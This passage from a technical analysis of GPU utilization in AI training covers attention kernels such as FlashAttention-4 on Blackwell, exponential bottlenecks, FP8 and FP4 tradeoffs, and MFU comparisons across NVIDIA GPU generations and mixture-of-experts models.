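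It does estimate delivered throughput, at about 1,375 TFLOP/s, or slightly less without padding. That is at least 1.9 times what the H100 could deliver at its average clock, while peak throughput rose 2.5-fold. Utilization in large 16-bit multiplications thus seems to have fallen between the two chips, from at most 74% to about 55%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the H100's utilization would be below 74% if its tensor cores were idle in some cycles, and because the two tests may have differed in cooling and power settings.

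### Why attention is harder

Attention runs in many parallel "heads". In each head, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a vector of typically 128 numbers. A first matrix product compares every query with every key to produce a table of scores. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. A second matrix product uses these weights to average the values.

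For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million scores per head. Writing the table to HBM and reading it back would take far longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, a family of kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022, avoids this by computing one tile of the table at a time and keeping the scores on the chip.

Zadouri and colleagues count the clock cycles that a Blackwell multiprocessor needs for one tile. Take 256 queries, 128 keys and a head size of 128:

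- **Matrix products.** Each of the two products takes 2 × 256 × 128 × 128 FLOPs, for a total of 16.8 million. At Blackwell's BF16 rate of 8,192 FLOPs per cycle, this takes 2,048 cycles.
- **Exponentials.** The tile has 256 × 128 = 32,768 scores. The special function units compute 16 exponentials per cycle, so this also takes 2,048 cycles.
- **Shared memory.** Reading the inputs of the two products takes 1,536 cycles.

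On Hopper, which does 4,096 FLOPs per cycle, the same matrix products take 4,096 cycles and the exponentials still take 2,048. A Hopper kernel can therefore compute all its exponentials while the matrix products run, using only half of that time. On the B200 and GB200, the two take equally long, so the kernel reaches the peak only if they overlap perfectly.

The table extends the count to FP8 and FP4, which speed up only the matrix products. It assumes that all exponentials run on the special function units and that nothing else slows the kernel.

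| GPU and format | Matrix cycles | Exponential cycles | Highest utilization, perfect overlap | Highest utilization, no overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, BF16 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 100% | 67% |
| H100, FP8 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100% | 50% |
| GB200, BF16 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100% | 50% |
| GB200, FP8 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 50% | 33% |
| GB200, FP4 | 512 | 2,048 | 25% | 20% |
| GB300, BF16 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 100% | 67% |
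| GB300, FP8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% | 50% |
| GB300, FP4 | 341 | 1,024 | 33% | 25% |

*Utilization is relative to the peak of the format in each row.*

With perfect overlap, a tile on the GB200 takes 2,048 cycles in every format, because the exponentials take that long. Attention in FP8 or FP4 would be no faster than in BF16, and throughput could never exceed the BF16 peak. This is the strongest form of the argument for falling utilization, but it holds only if software keeps computing exponentials in the same way.

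### How FlashAttention-4 avoids the bottleneck

FlashAttention-4, the version that Zadouri and colleagues wrote for Blackwell, changes this in several ways.

The kernel first overlaps exponentials with matrix products. It splits the 256 queries into two groups of 128 and alternates between them, so the tensor cores multiply matrices for one group while other units compute the softmax for the other group.

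It also moves some of the exponentials to the CUDA cores, which would otherwise be mostly idle. Software can compute 2^3.7, for example, as 2^3 × 2^0.7. Multiplying by 2^3 only changes the exponent bits of a floating-point number, and a short polynomial approximates 2^0.7. The kernel does this for 10–25% of the scores, because doing it for all of them would take too many registers. At 25%, the special function units need 1,536 cycles per tile, fewer than the 2,048 that the matrix products need.

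The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the hardware's, but this makes almost no difference to the result. The kernel rounds the weights to BF16 before the second product, and that rounding error is more than 40 times as large as the polynomial's. On 99% of inputs, the rounded result is within one BF16 step of the hardware's.

The kernel also saves work by rescaling less often. Exponentials of large scores can overflow, so softmax normally first subtracts the largest score in a row from every score in the row. A kernel that processes the row in tiles can only use the largest score so far. When a later tile contains a larger one, the kernel must multiply its accumulated output by a correction factor. FlashAttention-4 skips this correction unless the maximum has risen enough to change the scale by a factor of more than 256. The final division uses a sum with the same scale as the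 output, so skipping the correction does not change the result apart from rounding.

Blackwell's tensor memory makes the overlap easier because it frees registers for the softmax. It also lets a separate group of threads rescale the output while the next products are running.

In the backward pass, shared memory limits speed more than exponentials do. A tile of 128 queries and 128 keys needs five matrix products, which take 2,560 cycles, while its exponentials take 1,024. Shared memory traffic takes 3,328 cycles, so the tensor cores could be active at most 77% of the time. FlashAttention-4 uses Blackwell's ability to pair multiprocessors, which cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles and raises the limit to 95%. Pairing also halves the number of times the kernel must add partial gradients to a shared total in HBM.

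With these changes, attention on a B200 reached up to 1,605 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 71% of the peak, according to the article by Zadouri and colleagues that accompanied the code (the paper gives 1,613). The kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in the programming language Triton. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN perform similarly.

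### Attention from the A100 to the B200

FlashAttention has had a version for each of the last three GPU generations. FlashAttention-2 (Dao, 2023) reached up to 73% of peak 16-bit throughput on an A100 but only about 35% on an H100, because it did not use the H100's new instructions. FlashAttention-3 (Shah et al., 2024), written for the H100, raised utilization on that chip to 75%.

| GPU | Kernel | Format | Best forward throughput (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
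|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 16-bit | 230 | 73% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | 16-bit | about 350 | 35% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | 16-bit | 740 | 75% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | FP8 | about 1,200 | 61% |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | BF16 | 1,605 | 71% |

At fixed precision, the best attention kernels have thus reached about the same share of peak throughput in each generation, even though the ratio of matrix to exponential throughput doubled from the H100 to the B200. The large drop came from running an old kernel on a new chip, and FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 at all.

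An H100 in FP8 has the same ratio of matrix to exponential cycles as a B200 in BF16. FlashAttention-3 reached 61% utilization on the H100 in FP8, while FlashAttention-4 reached 71% on the B200 in BF16. The improvement probably comes from both the new software techniques and the B200's tensor memory.

Later work raised BF16 utilization on the B200 further. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) removed the remaining corrections from the main loop of the forward pass. Subtracting any constant from a row of scores leaves the softmax result unchanged, so the kernel subtracts a constant chosen in advance and never has to correct for a new maximum. It also computes all its exponentials with integer and multiply-add instructions instead of using the special function units. On a B200 with a 1,000-watt power limit, it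 reached 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of the peak, while FlashAttention-4 reached 1,583 TFLOP/s in the same test.

The faster method is less accurate. For texts of 32,768 tokens, its relative error in the query gradients was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. The approximation also fails if scores fall outside a certain range, so software has to check for this or use the slower method.

In a profile of one forward pass, the tensor cores were active for 2,048 of the 2,125 cycles each tile took, or 96%. Removing the idle cycles would speed up the kernel by only 3.7%. Programmers have therefore nearly eliminated the bottleneck from computing exponentials in this operation on the B200.

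But a kernel with few idle cycles can still be far from the peak. The profile came from a B200 with a 750-watt limit. Stashuk and colleagues estimate that the forward pass averaged 1,128 TFLOP/s over five text lengths in a separate test at that limit, or 50% of the peak. If the tensor cores were active in 96% of cycles throughout, the clock must have averaged roughly 1 GHz, a little over half its rated speed. At 1,000 watts, the average for the same text lengths was about 1,690 TFLOP/s. Throughput was 50% higher with a power limit 33% higher, so power is probably not the only difference. The two tests also used different batch sizes and memory layouts, and it is unclear from the records what clock settings applied at 750 watts.

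The best results also come from a case that matters little for language models, in which every token attends to every other. Training a language model requires a backward pass and a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones.

| Tokens per text | Forward, no mask | Forward, causal | Backward, no mask | Backward, causal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 69% | 31% | 44% | 25% |
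| 8,192 | 78% | 62% | 65% | 56% |
| 32,768 | 79% | 66% | 59% | 59% |

*Share of the B200's BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s that the kernel of Stashuk and colleagues reached at 1,000 watts.*

With a causal mask, later tokens have more keys to process than earlier ones. The kernel then has less independent work to overlap with the softmax, and multiprocessors that finish early wait for the others. Both problems shrink as sequences get longer. FlashAttention-4 shows the same pattern and is 1.5% faster than the newer kernel in the causal forward pass.

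For causal texts of 8,192 tokens, the forward and backward passes together ran at about 58% of peak. The backward pass recomputes the attention scores, so the kernel performs seven matrix products, but MFU includes only six. This reduces the kernel's contribution to MFU to 49%, compared with 79% for the best forward result.

### Attention in FP4

Relying on hardware exponentials would limit attention on a GB200 to 2,500 TFLOP/s in any format. Hu's FP4 kernel, Direct-P, reached 2,998 TFLOP/s on a GB200, above that limit, and 3,159 on a B300.

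Direct-P avoids most of the work between the two matrix products. A 4-bit number can take only eight non-negative values, so computing an exponential accurately is wasted work if the kernel immediately rounds it to one of them. Direct-P replaces the exponential with a linear function of the score, chosen so that rounding usually gives the right 4-bit value. It then uses the sum of the rounded values as the softmax denominator, so the weights still add up to one.

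Utilization is low despite the high throughput. On the GB200, 2,998 TFLOP/s is 30% of the FP4 peak, and on the B300, 3,159 TFLOP/s is about 21% of the 15,000 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for the GB300. Direct-P was on average 2.0 times as fast as BF16 attention on a GB200, and at best 2.13 times, although the FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak. Large matrix multiplications ran 3.4 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. The gain from lower precision therefore depends heavily on how much work the kernel does besides multiplication.

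Computing exponentials is no longer the main obstacle. A test version of the kernel that skipped nearly all the work of computing weights, and therefore gave wrong answers, took only 5% less time. Hu traces much of the remaining loss to the capacity of tensor memory. The kernel needs space for two tiles of scores and two tiles of output, which fill all 512 columns. The tensor cores have to wait until the second matrix product has finished with the previous tile of scores before there is space for the next one.

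The kernel took 6–8% less time on the B300 than on the GB200 for texts of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, but 2% more at 32,768 tokens. The B300's higher FP4 peak and faster exponentials helped so little because its tensor memory is the same size as the GB200's.

Direct-P is also much less accurate than BF16 attention. On random inputs, its output had a relative error of about 34% against BF16. A kernel from the research group HAO AI Lab keeps the softmax weights and values in FP8 and uses FP4 only for the first product. Its output was much closer to BF16, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 compared with 0.94 for Direct-P. Its developers reported up to 2,677 TFLOP/s on a GB300.

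When Hu used FP4 for the weights and values in the second product, every training run diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise instead of fall. The version that trained stably uses FP8 for that product and for most of the backward pass. Its backward kernel took 0.356 milliseconds for one layer, compared with 0.501 in BF16, but preparing the gradients in FP8 took another 0.152. The complete backward operation therefore took 0.508 milliseconds, slightly longer than in BF16.

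### From kernels to training steps

Much of a kernel's gain disappears in a full training step. Hu's measurements on a single GB200 follow the gain outwards from the attention kernel:

| What was timed | Speedup over BF16 |
|---|---:|
| Forward attention kernel, no mask (Direct-P) | up to 2.13 |
| Attention with the matrix products around it, forward and backward | 1.25 |
| Complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model, one text at a time | 1.09 |
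| Complete update, four texts at a time | 1.14 |

The first row comes from the kernel that was too inaccurate for training, so the rows do not all measure the same software. The second and third rows can be compared more directly. Attention and the matrix products around it took 2.656 milliseconds per layer in BF16 and 2.133 in low precision, which saves 16.7 milliseconds over 32 layers. The complete update became 20.3 milliseconds shorter, falling from 260.3 to 240.0. One can therefore predict most of the gain from a benchmark that includes the neighbouring operations, if one also knows how long the rest of the update takes.

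Narrower benchmarks are less reliable and can overstate or understate the gain in training speed. In Hu's tests of polynomial functions, the replacement that sped up training by 2.9% had made the forward pass of attention 2.05 times as fast. The replacement that sped up training by 8.0%, in an MoE model's experts, had made the activation function only 0.3% faster forward and 0.5% faster backward when timed alone. The isolated test probably missed savings from combining the activation with neighbouring operations, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory.

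The matrix multiplication results can also help explain the utilization of a whole step. In Hu's 8-billion-parameter test with four texts at a time, the BF16 version processed 19,173 tokens per second. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, this is about 924 TFLOP/s, or 37% of the GB200's peak. If the matrix multiplications ran at 55% of the peak, as in the sustained test by Pedersen and colleagues, they took about two-thirds of the step. The true share may be lower, because the chip uses less power between multiplications and can then run them at a higher clock speed. On this estimate, most of the gap between 37% and 100% arises inside the multiplications, before any communication or data loading.

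By the same estimate, if FP4 made two-thirds of the step run 3.4 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole step would run about 1.9 times as fast. Hu's separate NVFP4 training run, which kept attention and the output layer in BF16, was only 1.47 times as fast as BF16. Its steps also included converting numbers to FP4, which the multiplication benchmark leaves out.

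## Evidence from training the same model on successive GPUs

Training benchmarks include the communication and waiting that kernel tests leave out. The model and number format must stay the same across GPUs to isolate the effect of the chip. Such comparisons show that utilization fell sharply from the A100 to the H100, then changed little with the GB200.

### From the A100 to the H100

For *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models in BF16 on separate clusters of A100s and H100s. Both clusters had eight GPUs per server, connected by NVLink within each server and by slower InfiniBand between servers.

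The results depend on how the software divides the work. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different texts. The team used a version called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which also splits the weights across GPUs, so each GPU must collect a layer's weights from the others before using them. Software can combine FSDP with tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices, or pipeline parallelism, which gives successive layers to different GPUs. The best combination varies by chip, so the team tried several on each chip and compared the chips using the fastest one for each.

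MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100, a relative drop of 32%, compared with the 22% estimated from memory bandwidth. Delivered throughput still rose 2.2-fold, from about 186 to 404 TFLOP/s per GPU, but peak throughput rose 3.2-fold.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the fall to communication. NVLink bandwidth rose by only 50% between the two chips, and the network between servers doubled in speed. An H100 finishes each layer sooner, leaving less time to fetch the next layer's weights in the background. Exposed communication rose by 12.83%.

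The extra waiting probably explains only about half of the fall in MFU. If the figure means 12.83 percentage points of the training step, and the A100s spent a tenth of their time waiting, the extra waiting would lower MFU from 60% to about 51%. The rest of the fall must have come from the computation itself. Slow memory and the H100's reduced clock under load are likely causes.

Old software accounts for a little of the drop in utilization. The team used FlashAttention-2, which is less than half as fast as FlashAttention-3 on an H100. But attention makes up only about 7% of the arithmetic in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that reads 4,096 tokens with a causal mask. FlashAttention-3 would have shortened each training step by roughly 5% and raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) to about 43%.

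How far utilization falls also depends on the set-up. Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model with small batches, which gives each GPU little computation to overlap with communication. Longer texts reduced exposed communication and raised utilization. The number of GPUs mattered as much as the chip. Going from 128 to 2,048 H100s with plain FSDP lowered throughput per GPU by 37%, and adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs then raised throughput by 53%.

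In a supplementary test, Fernandez and colleagues found that the earlier upgrade from the V100 to the A100 instead raised utilization, partly because the V100 lacked optimized kernels. They also expected systems like the GB200, which connect more GPUs with fast links, to relieve the communication bottleneck.

### From the H100 to the GB200 and GB300

NVIDIA publishes throughput for the same models on several generations of GPU. The table below shows results from release 26.02 of its training software, each divided by the GPU's dense peak for the number format. The page for the later release 26.08 has no H100 results. GPT-OSS 120B, from OpenAI, and Qwen3 235B, from Alibaba, are both MoE models.

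| Model and format | Number of GPUs | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 1,024 H100s; 256 of the others | 784 (39.6%) | 2,004 (40.1%) | 2,495 (49.9%) |
| Llama 3 70B, FP8 | 64 | 728 (36.8%) | 1,815 (36.3%) | 2,248 (45.0%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B, BF16 | 64 | 163 (16.5%) | 428 (17.1%) | 527 (21.1%) |
| Qwen3 235B, FP8 or MXFP8 | 256 | 242 (12.2%) | 806 (16.1%) | 974 (19.5%) |

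*Delivered throughput in TFLOP/s per GPU, with MFU in brackets. The Qwen3 runs used MXFP8 on the GB200 and GB300, a format the H100 does not support in hardware.*

From the H100 to the GB200, peak throughput rose 2.5-fold and delivered throughput rose 2.5- to 2.6-fold for the first three models, so utilization hardly changed. For all four models, utilization was 21–25% higher on the GB300 than on the GB200, which has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks.

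The apparent rise in MFU for Qwen3 235B on the GB200 is misleading. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a technical report from NVIDIA, Yan, Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured 320 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 H100s in BF16. That is a third more than the FP8 result in the table, although FP8 should be faster, so the FP8 run was probably poorly tuned. If it had matched the BF16 throughput, its MFU would have been 16.2%, the same as the GB200's in the table. In BF16, they measured 750 TFLOP/s per GPU on the GB200, so utilization fell slightly, from 32.4% on the H100 to 30.0%.

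Utilization in other MoE models both fell and rose on newer GPUs. In release 26.02.01, utilization for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small NVIDIA model, fell from 16.7% on the H100 to 15.1% on the GB200, then rose to 16.8% on the GB300. For DeepSeek-V3, Yan and colleagues report 368 TFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 H100s and 1,048 on 256 GB200s, a rise in utilization from 18.6% to 21.0%.

These benchmarks are NVIDIA's own, and differences in tuning can affect throughput more than differences between chips. Between releases 26.02 and 26.02.01, throughput for Qwen3 30B on 16 H100s rose from 118 to 208 TFLOP/s, although NVIDIA lists the same layout and batch size for both. In release 26.02, Qwen3 235B ran at 399 TFLOP/s on the B300 and 563 on the older B200, a gap that is hard to attribute to hardware. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to tune its newest products more thoroughly.

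The Llama 3.1 405B comparison also favors the GB200 because the H100 run used four times as many GPUs, which tends to lower utilization. The Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B comparisons avoid this problem by using equal numbers of GPUs, though the H100 runs still divided the models differently.

All of the MoE benchmarks also force each expert to receive an equal number of tokens. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs that hold experts with fewer tokens have to wait. Utilization is therefore likely to be lower on every chip than in these benchmarks.

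### Fast links across a rack

From the H100 to the GB200, memory and links kept closer pace with peak throughput than in the previous upgrade. NVLink doubled in speed and now connects 72 GPUs instead of 8.

For MoE models, the larger group matters more than the faster links. Software usually spreads the experts over several GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Yan and colleagues timed the outward trip for a model with 256 experts:

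| GPUs sharing the experts | H100 (microseconds) | GB200 (microseconds) | GB200 speedup |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 661 | 391 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1,485 | 578 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 3,064 | 612 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 4,626 | 675 | 6.9 |

Eight H100s fit in one server, so all their traffic stays on NVLink. At that size, the GB200's speed advantage is slightly smaller than its bandwidth advantage. With more than eight H100s, some tokens have to cross the slower network between servers. Going from 8 to 64 GPUs made sending tokens take seven times as long on H100s, but only 1.7 times as long on GB200s.

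Dense models benefit too. In one benchmark run of Llama 3.1 405B on 2,496 GB200s, NVIDIA divided each copy of the model among 64 GPUs in a single rack. It split the matrices four ways, the texts two ways and the layers eight ways (4 × 2 × 8 = 64). All the resulting traffic stayed on NVLink. The 39 copies exchanged only gradients and other data-parallel traffic over the network between racks.

Comparing the GB200 with the B200 can separate the effect of the links from that of the chip, because the B200 has nearly the same processor but comes in servers of eight GPUs. In release 26.02, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,028 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB200s and at 699 on 256 B200s. The GB200 was 47% faster although its peak is only 11% higher, so its MFU was 20.6%, compared with 15.5% for the B200. The advantage disappears when a model fits on eight GPUs. In release 26.02.01, Qwen3 30B ran at 607 TFLOP/s on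 eight GB200s and 614 on eight B200s.

Smaller NVLink groups also force developers into less efficient layouts. On the B200, NVIDIA split DeepSeek-V3's experts among only eight GPUs to keep the traffic inside a server. Each GPU then held 32 of the 256 experts in a layer, compared with 4 on the GB200. To fit the model in memory, NVIDIA had to divide the layers into 16 pipeline stages instead of 4. A longer pipeline leaves more GPUs idle at the beginning and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and empties.

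Good software can recover part of the loss. With experts spread over 64 GPUs, GPT-OSS 120B ran at 219 TFLOP/s on B200s and 428 TFLOP/s on GB200s. When NVIDIA spread the experts over only eight GPUs in the next release, B200 throughput rose to 373 TFLOP/s.

### More memory and more power

Memory capacity affects utilization, even though it is not part of a chip's machine balance. An H100 has 80 GB and a GB200 has up to 192 GB. For DeepSeek-V3, the extra memory let Yan and colleagues use four pipeline stages instead of eight and avoid splitting the attention matrices. They also recomputed only one type of intermediate result, compared with four on the H100, and less recomputation raises MFU.

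The GB300 shows that utilization can rise with no change in peak throughput or bandwidth. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's training lead over the GB200 to larger memory and a higher power limit. More memory can't be the whole explanation, because throughput rose by 24% for Llama 3 70B and 23% for GPT-OSS 120B with the same listed layout and batch sizes on both chips. Much of that gain probably comes from the higher power limit, which lets the tensor cores hold a higher clock speed. The GB300 also computes exponentials faster, which may help.

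The benchmarking company KRAI compared the H200, a Hopper GPU, with the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. KRAI reports in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 30–35% longer on GH200s than on the same number of H200s. Both GPUs have the same peak throughput, so utilization was about a quarter lower on the GH200s. KRAI considers power the main reason, as the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700.

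### Why mixture-of-experts models have lower utilization

MFU differs more between model types than between generations of chips. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, had an MFU of 39.6% on H100s, while DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, reached only 24.0% on GB300s in release 26.02. This suggests that a lab's utilization can fall substantially when it replaces a dense model with an MoE model, even if it keeps the same GPUs.

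Yan and colleagues measured how much of the run time goes to matrix multiplication: about 70% in Llama 3 405B and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3. If these shares apply to the GB200, they help break down its utilization. Llama's multiplications would have to run at about 57% of the FP8 peak to produce an MFU of 40%. DeepSeek-V3's would have to run at a little over 41% to produce 20.6%. The MoE model therefore spends less time multiplying, and its multiplications may be less efficient as well. (This ignores attention's own matrix products, so the rates are approximate.)

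One cause is the size of the matrices. If a GPU spreads one text of 4,096 tokens evenly over 256 experts, with eight experts per token, each expert receives only 128 tokens, far fewer than the roughly 460 that a GB200 needs in FP8. Sharing the experts among 64 GPUs solves this, because each expert then receives 8,192 tokens from 64 texts. But most of those tokens have to come from other GPUs, so the larger matrices require more communication.

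DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and each sends tokens to experts and collects the results, which makes 116 exchanges in one forward pass. Without optimization, these exchanges can take up to 60% of training time when the experts span several servers. On H100s, the communication program DeepEP reduced the share to 30–40%. Overlapping the remaining communication with computation from another batch cut the time spent waiting on it to below 5%.

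DeepEP occupies 20 of the H100's 132 multiprocessors to hide communication in this way, and Yan and colleagues estimate that this makes matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient. MFU would therefore be lower, even though a breakdown of the step would show almost no exposed communication. On the GB200, expert traffic stays on NVLink, and the team did not need the overlap.

MoE models also involve more non-arithmetic work. The software has to choose experts for every token, sort the tokens by expert and put the results back in order. Even after optimization, routing and sorting add about 9% to the time for a layer.

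The last major cause is the time the CPU takes to launch each kernel. A launch takes several microseconds, and MoE models need many small kernels. FP8 adds more kernels to convert the numbers. The GPU sits idle if it finishes a kernel before the CPU has launched the next one. A faster GPU makes this more likely, in line with the general argument for falling utilization. Yan and colleagues found that CPU overhead became the main bottleneck for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 with FP8 and fast links.

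Programmers can avoid much of this delay with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it with a single launch. It works best when every matrix has a fixed size, but the number of tokens per expert changes from step to step. In 2026, NVIDIA modified its kernels to read these sizes from GPU memory, which let it record a complete training step. This change and the merging of small kernels sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. The overhead had therefore taken up almost half of the smaller model's training time.

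### A check against MLPerf

MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, provides some independent evidence. Companies submit their own results, but under common rules and with review. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, each test measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, and the Closed division requires everyone to use the same model. Results for language models vary by roughly 5% in either direction.

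MLCommons (2025) added Llama 3.1 405B in version 5.0 of MLPerf Training, which also included the first GB200 results. In NVIDIA's summary of the verified times, training took 269.12 minutes on 512 Hopper GPUs and 121.09 minutes on 512 GB200s, both using FP8. The GB200 was 2.2 times as fast but had 2.5 times the peak throughput, so utilization fell by about 12% relative to Hopper. If the Hopper time were 5% longer and the GB200 time 5% shorter, the speedup would be 2.46, still slightly less than the increase in peak throughput.

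This suggests that the equal utilization for the 405B model in NVIDIA's tables partly results from the different numbers of GPUs. NVIDIA reports that the GB200 reached up to 1,960 TFLOP/s in this MLPerf test, or 39% of its peak, close to the 40% in the later tables. If the 512-GPU run achieved that rate, the Hopper GPUs ran at about 880 TFLOP/s, or 45% of their peak, compared with only 40% for the 1,024 H100s in NVIDIA's tables.

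Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs gives a more favourable result. Training time fell from 27.93 minutes on H100s to 11.14 on GB200s, a speedup of 2.51, which almost matches the increase in peak throughput. The whole model fits in the memory of one GB200, so the GPUs no longer have to exchange parts of it. NVIDIA's later, unverified times imply a speedup of only 2.1 over the H200, which has larger and faster memory than the H100. Part of the GB200's gain over the H100 therefore came from relieving a memory shortage that the H200 had already reduced.

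MLPerf times are a less direct measure than throughput, because they also depend on how quickly the model learns. In the Open division of version 6.0, HPE cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack from 475 to 50 minutes by changing the batch size and the warm-up period at the start of training, which that division allows. Comparisons between chips also need equal numbers of GPUs, because training time doesn't fall in proportion to cluster size. The cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, according to its statement to MLCommons, so four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast.

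Some published speedups are larger because they also include a change of number format. NVIDIA reports that in version 5.1, the round after the GB200's first results, 512 GB200s trained Llama 3.1 405B at 3.2 times the speed of 512 H100s in version 5.0, and 512 GB300s reached 4.2 times. The version 5.1 runs used NVFP4, while the H100 runs used FP8.

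## Evidence from changing precision on the same GPU

At fixed precision, utilization fell sharply with one GPU upgrade but changed little with the next. When precision was lowered on a single GPU, utilization fell in every comparison below, measured against the peak throughput of the format in use. Achieved throughput still rose each time, by as little as 2% and as much as twofold.

### From BF16 to FP8 on the H100

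*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for three dense models in BF16 and FP8, measured on NVIDIA's own H100 cluster. FP8 has twice the peak throughput of BF16, so the speedup from switching to FP8 is twice the ratio of FP8 MFU to BF16 MFU. Amdahl's law then gives the low-precision share, which is the fraction of the step that sped up.

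| Model | H100s | BF16 MFU | FP8 MFU | Speedup | Low-precision share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% | 1.59 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32 | 0.49 |

*The speedups and shares are calculated from the MFU figures.*

The FP8 percentages are based on the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Patel and Nishball put the cost of training GPT-3 in FP8 at 54.2 cents per million tokens, at $1.42 per GPU-hour, which implies about 764 TFLOP/s, or 39% of that peak.

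All three models reached about 54% utilization in BF16, but the smaller ones lost more in FP8. NVIDIA's *Performance Tuning Guide* explains why. The standard FP8 recipe speeds up only the linear layers, which multiply activations by weights. The arithmetic in these layers grows with the square of the model's width, while attention and element-wise operations such as normalization grow only in proportion to it, so linear layers take a smaller share of the time in a narrower model. The guide says FP8 is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as BF16, which corresponds to a low-precision share between 0.33 and 0.67.

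Going from 64 to 2,048 GPUs also slowed Llama 3 70B more in FP8, making each step 7% longer, compared with about 1.5% in BF16. In absolute terms, the added time was more than three times as long in FP8, even though each GPU had the same amount of work in both formats. This is probably because computation finished sooner in FP8 and so overlapped with less of the communication.

Moving arithmetic to a lower precision speeds up training less than the share moved would suggest. In *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training small models with consumer RTX 5090 GPUs, FP8 covered 72% of the computation and sped up training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1.36. If 72% of the step had become twice as fast, the speedup would have been 1.56. The measured speedup is equivalent to making only 53% of the step twice as fast.

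### From FP8 to FP4 on Blackwell

Halving precision again, from MXFP8 to NVFP4, lowers utilization further. NVIDIA lists results in both formats for two dense Llama models in release 26.02 of its training software.

| Model and GPU | MXFP8 | NVFP4 | Throughput gain | Low-precision share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | 1,983 (39.7%) | 2,716 (27.2%) | 37% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | 2,349 (47.0%) | 3,365 (22.4%) | 43% | 0.45 |
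| Llama 3 70B, GB200 | 1,623 (32.5%) | 2,004 (20.0%) | 23% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, GB300 | 2,064 (41.3%) | 3,056 (20.4%) | 48% | 0.49 |

*Delivered throughput in TFLOP/s per GPU, with MFU in brackets. The 405B runs used 256 GPUs and the 70B runs used 64.*

For the 405B model on the GB200, throughput rose by a factor of 1.37 while the peak doubled, so the low-precision share is (1 − 1/1.37) / (1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.54. Throughput rose more on the GB300 than on the GB200, but MFU still fell by half because the GB300's peak triples between the two formats.

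In three of the four pairs, both runs divided the model among GPUs in the same way. In the fourth, the 405B model on the GB300, the MXFP8 run split the matrices two ways and the texts two ways, while the NVFP4 run split only the matrices, four ways. NVIDIA also tested ordinary FP8, which uses one scale for a whole matrix, with the same layout as the NVFP4 run, and it delivered 2,495 TFLOP/s. NVFP4 was 35% faster than that, which lowers the low-precision share to 0.39.

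MXFP8 is generally a slightly weak baseline because its small blocks need more scale factors. In release 26.02.01, ordinary FP8 trained the 405B model 8% faster than MXFP8 on GB300s with identical layouts. For Llama 3 70B on the GB200, NVIDIA's fastest FP8 configuration in release 26.02 delivered 1,815 TFLOP/s, so switching from it to NVFP4 would have gained only 10%. However, unlike the NVFP4 run, that FP8 run used fully sharded data parallelism.

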